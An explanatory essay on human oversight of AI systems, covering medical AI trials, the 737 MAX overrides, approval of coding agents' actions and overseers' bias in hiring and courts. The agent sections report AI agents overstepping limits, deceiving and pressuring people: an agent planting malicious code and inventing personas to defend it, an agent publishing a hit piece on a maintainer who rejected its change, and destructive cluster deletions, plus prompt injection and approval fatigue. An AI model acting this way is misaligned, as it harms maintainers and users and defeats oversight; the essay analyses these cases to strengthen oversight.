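Results from large medical trials are more encouraging. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. It also caught a larger share of the cancers present (80.5 against 73.8 per cent) while clearing the same share of healthy women (98.5 per cent). In signal detection terms, the readers' sensitivity improved, because false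 alarms would also have risen if they had only lowered their threshold.

Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, gives similar results. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients with software that highlighted possible growths and in 40.4 per cent without it. But when 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

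Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how easily doctors can check the output. Colonoscopy software marks a spot on the screen that the doctor can quickly re-examine, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. This is plausible, but the GPT-4 trial did not test it, and the studies differ in other ways. The screening and colonoscopy trials compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it, so they did not test whether doctors with AI did better than the AI alone. They also used tools that mostly worked, while Dratsch and Schlicker planted errors to see how people would respond. A hospital could therefore benefit greatly from a good tool and still have no protection when it fails.

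### Do skills fade?

An overseer who has to take over needs to be able to do the job unaided. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a Polish study suggesting that this ability may decline quickly. The 19 doctors in the study, at four centres, had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without AI. But the patients in the two periods differed, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect the detection rate.

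Two later studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before the period with AI and 27.2 per cent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors found more with AI but kept no clear benefit after it was removed. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors in Japan for three years and saw no drop in the doctors' detection without AI. Those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, cautions that the study took place at a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI system.

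The evidence that AI makes colonoscopists less skilled is therefore weak, though the studies do not fully contradict each other. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in spotting the smallest ones. Colonoscopy may also be a poor guide to how AI affects skill in other jobs. Doctors who use detection software still steer the camera and watch the screen throughout, so they keep practising. A pilot on a long flight on autopilot does not get the same practice at flying by hand.

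### A control that comes too late

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had a control that could disconnect the faulty automation. The software, called MCAS, followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the pilots were in the same position as any human on the loop. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor was wrong. Two cockpit switches could cut power to the motor that MCAS used to move the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

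In October 2018, the day before the first crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 did not use them. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor set off several other warnings that distracted the pilots. They brought the nose back up more than twenty times before losing control.

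By the second crash, in March 2019, Boeing had reminded airlines about the switches, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use them. But MCAS had already moved the stabiliser a long way, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the wheel that moves the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

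The Lion Air crew did not realise that they needed to use a control that still worked, and although the Ethiopian crew knew to use it, by then it was no longer enough. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within about four seconds. Gaube and colleagues rank handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails, as the least demanding form of effective oversight. Detecting errors comes next, followed by person and machine together outperforming either alone. That ranking seems wrong when the person has only seconds to act.

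An override prevents harm only if the overseer has time to notice the problem, understand it, and choose and carry out a response, and the machine has time to react, before the harm becomes unavoidable. An organisation can time this sequence in a drill, provided the participants don't know which fault is coming or when. If the sequence takes 20 seconds and the danger develops in 10, the organisation needs an automatic safeguard or a slower system.

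### Stopping in a safe state

Under the EU AI Act, overseers of high-risk AI systems should be able, where appropriate, to halt the system in a safe state. Switching a system off does not always make it safe. An insulin pump that stops leaves its user without insulin, a self-driving car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Designers have to identify the safe state for each stage of the task in advance and make sure the system can still reach it after a partial failure. On the Ethiopian flight, cutting the power stopped MCAS but also disabled the motor the pilots needed to reverse its effects.

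Stopping software that makes decisions about people may leave its earlier decisions in force. If Michigan's unemployment agency had switched off MIDAS, it would have prevented new false accusations, but deductions from people's wages would have continued until someone suspended them too. To stop the system safely, the agency would also have had to freeze the penalties and find everyone affected.

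Somebody also has to do the work while the system is off. If a breast-screening programme used AI to cut its radiologists' reading by 44 per cent and then moved the spare radiologists to other jobs, going back to the old method would immediately increase the reading by nearly 80 per cent. The programme would have to keep enough radiologists available or accept that women would wait longer for results. If it did neither, its managers would be under pressure to keep using a tool they had reason to distrust.

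Overseers need permission to stop the system on incomplete evidence. If an employer punishes them for stopping a system that turns out to be working, they learn to wait until they are certain, and by then the harm may have happened. One remedy is to agree beforehand on what triggers a stop, such as a set number of confirmed misses in a week for a scan-reading tool. The person on duty can then act on a count of misses and does not have to defend a hunch to colleagues who still trust the tool.

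## Security and the approval of AI agents' actions

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and acts on other systems. From one instruction, it might read a company's files, write to its customers and change its records. Security is therefore a bigger concern than with a tool that only marks scans. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. An agent can also take an unauthorised step without an attacker, because it misreads a request or goes further than its user wanted.

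A radiologist checking an AI tool's flag judges one output and can look at the same scan as the tool. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe why overseeing an agent is harder. Plans, commands and results appear faster than anyone can read them, an early mistake can spread through later steps, and some steps are irreversible. The overseer often relies on the agent's own account of its work, which may leave out failures or misstate the reasons for its actions.

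Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Many mistakes are harmless, but someone who checks only the finished work may find a harmful one too late. Developers have therefore made agents stop and ask permission along the way, which puts a human in the loop for individual actions.

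### Where an approval protects

Suppose a shop asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records and write to the customers affected. The agent first reads the customer files, which changes nothing, and an approver who sees only a file name has little to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that reads files without a check. It also edits files inside its project without one, because the user can review and undo those edits. Reading still carries some risk, since a file may contain planted instructions or confidential data that the agent could pass on. The shop would protect itself better by deciding beforehand which files the agent can open than by approving them one at a time.

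Next, the agent drafts a message to the customers. Approval is most useful here, because nobody can take the message back once it is sent, and the approver can read all of it, check the recipients and judge whether the shop would want to say this. Requests for this kind of approval need not be frequent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because an AI model classified the actions, often with little context.

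Finally, the agent asks to change the database. This could do the most damage, but the approver may see only a line of code, which can be well written and still apply to the wrong records. Anthropic describes a user who said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user knows which job they meant, so they can catch this if the request names the job clearly. The shop's approver would similarly need to see how many records will change. If the request shows 4,000 and the shop expected 40, even a tired approver will notice. A working backup may protect the shop more than approval does, because it still helps when the approver misses the mistake.

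The shop could also ask the agent for a plan at the start. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests to take an action, so people seem to take plans more seriously than single requests. But an agent may not follow its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

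### How often people say yes

Coding agents have usually asked for approval of far more than the irreversible steps. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user for approval. When a second AI system reviewed those 720 instead, it refused seven. If only those seven were worth stopping, a person would have had to answer about 100 requests to find each one.

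Many users stop answering approval requests. At OpenAI, some gave the agent full access, and a sizeable minority wrote standing permissions broad enough to cover almost any program. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. When requests do appear, users approve 97 per cent of them.

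Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that approval rate, like a low override rate, does not by itself show carelessness. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automated checker that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

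The testers worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the gap is very large. The testers caught only six commands that the checker let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The checker does less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 cases in which Anthropic's agents had overstepped, it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Users know better than any checker what they agreed to, so people may be more useful when an agent asks what they meant than when it asks whether a command is safe. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the checker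 is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents, as now designed, overload the people who oversee them and also make them worse at oversight. Nobody can test in advance for everything an agent might do, so the user has to supervise it while it works. The user is also trying to get something done and has few means of judging each request. With extended use, they argue, "oversight degrades the overseer": people think less critically, lose practice at the underlying task and become worse at noticing problems. They add that developers may use people's approvals to train and evaluate later versions. Approvals given out of fatigue would then count as successes, and training would favour confident, easily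 skimmed accounts that discourage checking.

The developers' own figures support the premise about overload well, but the premise about declining ability has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues draw much of their evidence from other kinds of work, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, and the research on whether doctors lose skill is mixed. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This drop looks like fatigue, which a break might cure. But testers missed about 83 per cent even early on, before they had much time to tire, so a decline during the session cannot be the main reason they did so badly.

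In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) tested the premise more directly by following 669 developers before and after their projects began to use agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers on projects with no agent activity, so the agents were probably not the cause. Developers who worked with agents tested slightly more and wrote much longer descriptions of their changes. However, the study measured developers' behaviour, and developers can keep up good habits while becoming less able to spot subtle faults.

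Anthropic's figures also suggest that oversight does not simply decline with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to move from being in the loop, where they approve actions, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and intervene. This may be a sensible use of attention, but people mostly interrupted to add technical information or because the agent was slow, and the figures do not show how often interruptions prevented harm.

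Nobody has yet shown that the feedback through training happens, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. A similar problem can arise without any training. Cognizant, a technology services company, requires people to approve certain transactions that its agents initiate. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, its chief AI officer says the company delegates more as its trust in the agents grows. If a company bases that trust on a long run of approvals, it needs to know that the approvers examined what they approved.

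Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but the experienced users' habits suggest that people are adapting somewhat. The case for better approval requests doesn't depend on how well people adapt, since they miss most dangerous commands even before they tire.

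### Twice the code, half the comments

If people cannot keep up with what agents produce, more faulty work should get through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined this at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes. By April 2026 the average developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21. But the share of changes that reversed an earlier one, a sign that something had gone wrong, did not rise.

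Reviewers were overloaded, however, as each had about twice as many changes to handle as before. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers commented on 21 per cent of changes, down from 39 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

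One explanation is that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers replaced it well enough. Another is that reversals are a poor measure of the damage, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and a security weakness can go unnoticed in working code for years. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers had to fix more bugs soon after AI-written changes, but they had no data on security incidents or on how hard the code will be to maintain. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out problems that develop more slowly.

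The company had unusually generous AI budgets and is only one case, but other studies report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 survey respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 per cent for changes with no visible AI use. Awan's study also found thinner review of changes with no visible AI use.

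These findings provide little evidence about agents that act on live systems. A company can reverse a faulty code change, and tests may catch it before customers are affected. The shop in the earlier example could not take back a message once it had been sent to customers.

### Who caught the harmful change

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lost control of some agents during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented people to help persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

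Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas with no oversight role, was the first to notice the harmful code. He came across it while looking for projects to contribute to, and posted a warning. Two accounts, both controlled by the agent, replied and argued in detail that he was wrong, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts that Demir began to doubt himself, but then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code.

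AISI, which was running the agent, did not notice the activity until 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. They could have intervened at any time but did not know they needed to, because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

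AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the case does not show how often publicly available agents would behave this way. A person's success in one case also guarantees little. If Demir had been looking at a different project that week, the maintainer would have faced a harmful change and an apparently independent user vouching for it. AISI (2026) has since said that its test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

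Automated checks have stopped some agents' actions before they ran. Anthropic reports that a checker flagged commands from one of its own agents, which had tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress. A person could also have caught the commands, but only if the request had reached someone who was paying attention at that moment.

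### Approvers as targets

An agent that needs approval to finish its task can make progress by getting that approval, even for an action that should be refused. Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent built to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. This pressure can affect what the agent tells the approver even if the agent has no hostile purpose. An outside attacker who has planted instructions in a file may also influence the explanation the approver reads.

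Pressure on an approver can also take the form of a public attack. In February 2026, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The project requires a person who understands the change to vouch for any new code. According to the volunteer's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent then published an article attacking his character to shame him into accepting the change. This happened outside any test. An approver who expects such an attack for refusing a change has a reason to approve it that is unrelated to the code.

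Approvers therefore need information that the agent did not write. Demir got it by running the code himself. The second account's review should have counted for nothing because it came from the same agent, although it looked independent. In the shop, the approver could get the number of affected records from the database and the list of recipients from the mail system. When an agent summarises its past actions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking the summary against the raw record.

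Anthropic applied the same principle to its automated checker, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier steps. When the company included those explanations and results, the checker became worse at catching agents that had overstepped. Without them, however, the checker cannot check whether the agent found a job number in the system or made it up. A human approver can look the number up if they have access to the system and enough time.

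## Fairness and the overseer's own bias

An unfair decision is harder to spot than a dangerous command. A person can often recognise a dangerous command by reading it, but whether a decision is unfair may depend on how the system treated other people. Overseers also have their own preferences, which can correct the system's bias or add to it.

Fairness to an individual means people alike in every relevant way get the same result. Parity between groups means a system selects similar shares of each group, such as women and men. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) discusses both alongside the legal right not to suffer discrimination. EU law protects characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. It forbids treating someone worse because of one of these. It also forbids neutral-looking rules that put a protected group at a particular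 disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify them.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose hiring software rejects everyone who has taken a career break of more than a year. It treats applicants with the same history alike, but if more women than men have taken such breaks, it will select a smaller share of women. Whether that is unlawful depends on whether the employer can show that the job requires recent experience. Equal selection rates don't guarantee fairness either. If an employer chose the best tenth of the men and a random tenth of the women, the rates would match, but most of the best-qualified women would be rejected.

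### What a single case cannot show

A reviewer who reads one application at a time may notice unfairness to that applicant, such as a low score for time spent on maternity leave. A disparity between groups appears only across many decisions. Suppose a system approves 50 per cent of applicants from one group and 40 per cent from another. An auditor might accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the groups' true rates were equal (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap (the power). The number of cases the auditor needs from each group is then:

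*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. A reviewer who handled 20 cases a week, half from each group, would need about nine months to see all 770 cases, and would have to keep a tally. If only one applicant in ten belonged to the disadvantaged group, the total would rise to about 2,100 cases, or two years' work. An organisation that pooled the records of ten such reviewers could find the first gap in about four weeks.

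Researchers have also exposed bias among human recruiters by pooling cases. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs that were identical except for the name. An employer who received just one of these CVs had nothing to compare it with, but across all of them, White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones.

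The 385 cases per group are enough to find a gap, but proving that discrimination caused it takes further evidence, because applicants from the two groups may differ in their qualifications.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals who make the final choice prevent discrimination by software. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back.

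The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Hiring professionals chose whom to employ, and bankers chose whom to lend to. Both groups' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

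The warning made little difference. Participants followed the fair and the generic advice equally often, and afterwards rated the two versions equally fair. Neither version influenced their choices much. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

| Condition | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
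|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | German participants still favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Shifted against women | Shifted against Italians |

The professionals who worked alone chose a woman over an otherwise comparable man about 54 per cent of the time, although 51 per cent of all participants had said they preferred male applicants. So the gender bias that the fair AI reduced was against men. Both accounts of the study report that the generic AI moved choices away from women, but how far is less certain. The conference paper describes an overall switch to discrimination against women. The fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), finds that switch among male participants and a weaker bias against men overall.

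The fair AI did not change German participants' preference for German applicants. It ignored both nationality and gender, so its design does not explain why the gender bias weakened but the nationality bias persisted.

Participants had also stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three conditions. Fair advice did not weaken the preferences. The experiment also found no sign that it helped prejudiced people discriminate more precisely by giving them an accurate starting point to adjust, as some researchers had worried it would.

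The task was artificial, and participants earned only a few euros. Nobody had trained them to look for discrimination or asked them to prevent it. The experiment is good evidence that giving an experienced professional the final choice is not enough to prevent discrimination. It does not show how well a trained overseer would do if finding bias were their job.

### How advice can work when people mostly ignore it

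People who rarely followed the software still picked up its bias because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions. Suppose professionals accept the advice in one decision in ten and otherwise choose as if they had not seen it. If their own choices match the advice half the time by chance, they will appear to follow it 55 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), as in the experiment.

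Now suppose the advice always favours the man. These professionals would choose the woman in 54 per cent of pairs on their own, but with the advice they choose her in about 49 per cent (0.9 × 54). Over 10,000 decisions, about 540 fewer women get the job, even though the professionals ignore the advice nine times in ten. The real software also weighed other characteristics and did not always recommend the man, so the example shows only how the effect can arise.

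To remove bias, overseers therefore have to reject advice in the cases where it is biased; rejecting it often is not enough. Gaudeul and colleagues say their participants showed algorithm aversion, since most would have earned more by following either version of the software. The researchers did not test the software on a separate set of applicants, so its advantage may be overstated. But if the advantage was real, the professionals rejected useful advice and still adopted some of its bias.

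### The employer's interests

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops. Participants generally saw themselves as representing their employer, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. If the company seems to want a certain kind of customer, an overseer may see biased advice as good for business. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such an overseer may lack fitting intentions without being personally prejudiced.

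Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Someone who never learns what happened to the applicants cannot tell when they were wrong to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

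Guidance would be especially useful for qualities that are hard to measure. Participants thought they could judge "soft" attributes, such as performance in an interview, better than software could. They may be right, but personal preference can easily influence a vague impression of an interview without anyone noticing. An employer could ask overseers to name what the applicant said or did that justified the override.

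### Evidence from recruitment

An experiment at the University of Washington found that people can follow biased advice much more closely. Its 528 participants screened job applicants with simulated AI that favoured some racial groups. According to *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people chose applicants from different groups at equal rates without AI, but mirrored the AI's preferences when it was biased. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that they followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. That figure is a maximum, so it is not directly comparable with the 55 per cent in the European experiment. Since the participants showed no overall racial preference when they worked alone, the disparity seems to have come from the advice.

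Results from a working recruitment service are more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through them before searching the database or skip them and search straight away. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share of available men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means women are under-represented.

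| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, had recruiters contacted them all | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched | 0.854 |

Recruiters chose when to check the recommendations, partly based on the sector and how hard the vacancy looked, so the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may reflect different kinds of job. A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.791 for the candidates recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.876 for those they found afterwards in their own searches.

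The recruiters probably did not achieve this by deliberately picking women, because Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender. The ratio was higher among candidates whose CVs recruiters opened and those they contacted than among those they only saw. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny helped, and the pattern is consistent with that but does not prove it.

The ratio also measures only parity between groups. It compares the contacted candidates with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job. Jobindex does not know who was hired. An average can hide imbalances in particular fields. In childcare, for example, women held 63.7 per cent of the CVs, but recruiters contacted a larger share of the men.

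### Child protection and the courts

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of possible child neglect, and call screeners use the scores when deciding which families to investigate. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found that the software alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the screeners did. The finding held when they repeated the analysis with updated county data. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes the smaller disparities to screeners who considered the whole situation and allowed for the software's limitations.

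Software can also correct people's judgments. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection with the same title as Corrêa and colleagues' article, found that racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children shrank when workers could see a risk score. A low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children and rely less on a stereotype. In both studies, however, a smaller disparity does not by itself show that workers investigated the right families, because the gap could also narrow if workers overlooked more children who needed help.

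Kentucky introduced a risk assessment tool as part of a reform of bail, which lets defendants go free before trial. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that judges ignored the tool's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. This widened racial disparities in release, and the total number of releases did not rise.

Judges can create a racial disparity by overriding a tool's advice more often for one group than another, even when the advice itself has no disparity. Suppose a tool recommends release for 60 per cent of Black defendants and 60 per cent of white defendants, and judges detain everyone else. If judges reject a quarter of the release recommendations for Black defendants and a tenth of those for white defendants, they release 45 per cent of Black defendants and 54 per cent of white defendants. An auditor who tested only the software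 would miss this disparity.

In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. But they also spared some young defendants the longer sentences that following the tool would have produced. The economists Stevenson and Doleac studied these sentences and concluded that less biased scores do not necessarily lead to less biased decisions (cited in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, 2026).

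Judges' own bias weakens an argument that courts have used to defend risk scores. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes rulings by the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, which accepted the use of scores in sentencing as long as judges could decide how much weight to give them. Judges can use that discretion to correct a misleading score, but also to treat two people with the same score differently because of race.

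Overseers do not always use their discretion better when they have more information. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than an algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts that it did not. Judges who did worse were much more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address was a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. The finding is only suggestive because the study included so few judges, but it is a reason to teach overseers which facts predict the outcome as well as giving them the full file.

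### Does an overseer correct bias?

Corrêa and colleagues identify three claims about how human oversight makes AI fairer: overseers can correct the system's bias, they can be held accountable where software cannot, and they can bring context and empathy to a decision. Their example of empathy is a teacher who learns that a struggling student is caring for siblings and offers extra time.

The evidence supports the claim that overseers correct bias, but only for some overseers in some settings. Recruiters at Jobindex and call screeners in Allegheny County narrowed disparities, whereas judges in Kentucky widened them. In the two hiring experiments, people's choices shifted toward the biased advice. The recruiters and screeners were experienced people doing their usual work, which makes their results more realistic than those of the experiments, but the same is true of the Kentucky judges.

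An organisation therefore has to measure what its own overseers do. For each group, it can count how often overseers overrode the system's favourable and unfavourable recommendations. In Kentucky, this would have exposed the extra refusals of leniency for Black defendants. Comparing groups this way takes hundreds of cases, so whoever has systemic oversight has to do it, rather than individual reviewers.

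The claim about empathy complicates the one about bias, because an overseer who is free to consider someone's circumstances is also free to play favourites. A teacher may be quicker to ask about problems at home when a student reminds them of themselves. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals working without AI were less likely to choose applicants from the other country. One safeguard is to record the fact behind each exception, such as that a student is caring for siblings, rather than just a good impression of the student. Another teacher can then check the fact and make the same allowance for the next student in that position. Considering people individually may still be worthwhile as a form of respect, even where it does not make outcomes more equal.

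### Whose standard should the overseer apply?

The provider's standard of fairness may differ from the law's. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of a provider whose hiring software is supposed to select every group at a rate of at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, a threshold taken from US employment guidelines. If the software picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the software fails the test.

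With such small numbers, the failure means very little. Selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. Even if each man and each woman had the same 35 per cent chance of selection, fewer women than men would be selected about two times in five. The test can also miss real discrimination. Approval rates of 50 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women just pass it, even if the software marks applicants down for being women.

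Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's measure does not bind the overseer. Under the AI Act, overseers are expected to protect fundamental rights, so they have to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. This seems right, since otherwise a provider could decide how much discrimination its customers must accept. But this is a difficult task for someone in a personnel department, who cannot be expected to predict what a court would decide.

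Accuracy also cannot determine which software an overseer should choose. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic software predicted loan repayment correctly for 91.7 per cent of applicants, compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair version. An overseer who aimed only to reduce errors would choose the generic one. But a bank is generally not allowed to refuse a woman a loan because women in its data repaid less on average, even if the average is correct.

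The deployer is better placed than the provider or the individual overseer to turn the law into instructions. Corrêa and colleagues point out that providers often don't know where and on whom their systems will be used, and that the AI Act does not require them to work this out with deployers beforehand. A deployer could investigate whenever a system crosses the provider's threshold. With legal advice, it could also tell overseers which reasons for a decision are never acceptable and which need justification, and whom to tell about a suspicious pattern.

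Overseers should not try to close a gap between groups on their own. A reviewer who notices that the software has selected few women, and who then rejects a better-qualified man to make room for one, may be unlawfully discriminating against him. Rejecting him also would not fix the cause of the gap.

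## Transparency for overseers and for affected people

A loan officer who suspects that software has treated an applicant unfairly needs to know what the software relied on. The applicant needs to know enough to object, and a regulator or journalist may want to know whether the loan officer did anything. People call all of this transparency, but a bank can provide one part without the others. It could give its staff detailed explanations but send the applicant only a one-line refusal, or tell her that its team had reviewed the case when nobody had.

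### What a loan officer can see

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan to a self-employed translator, and a loan officer can override it. The screen might show a confidence score of 80 per cent. If the score is well calibrated, about 80 in every 100 recommendations with that score are right. The officer can use the score to decide which cases to examine most closely, but it doesn't show what might be wrong with this recommendation.

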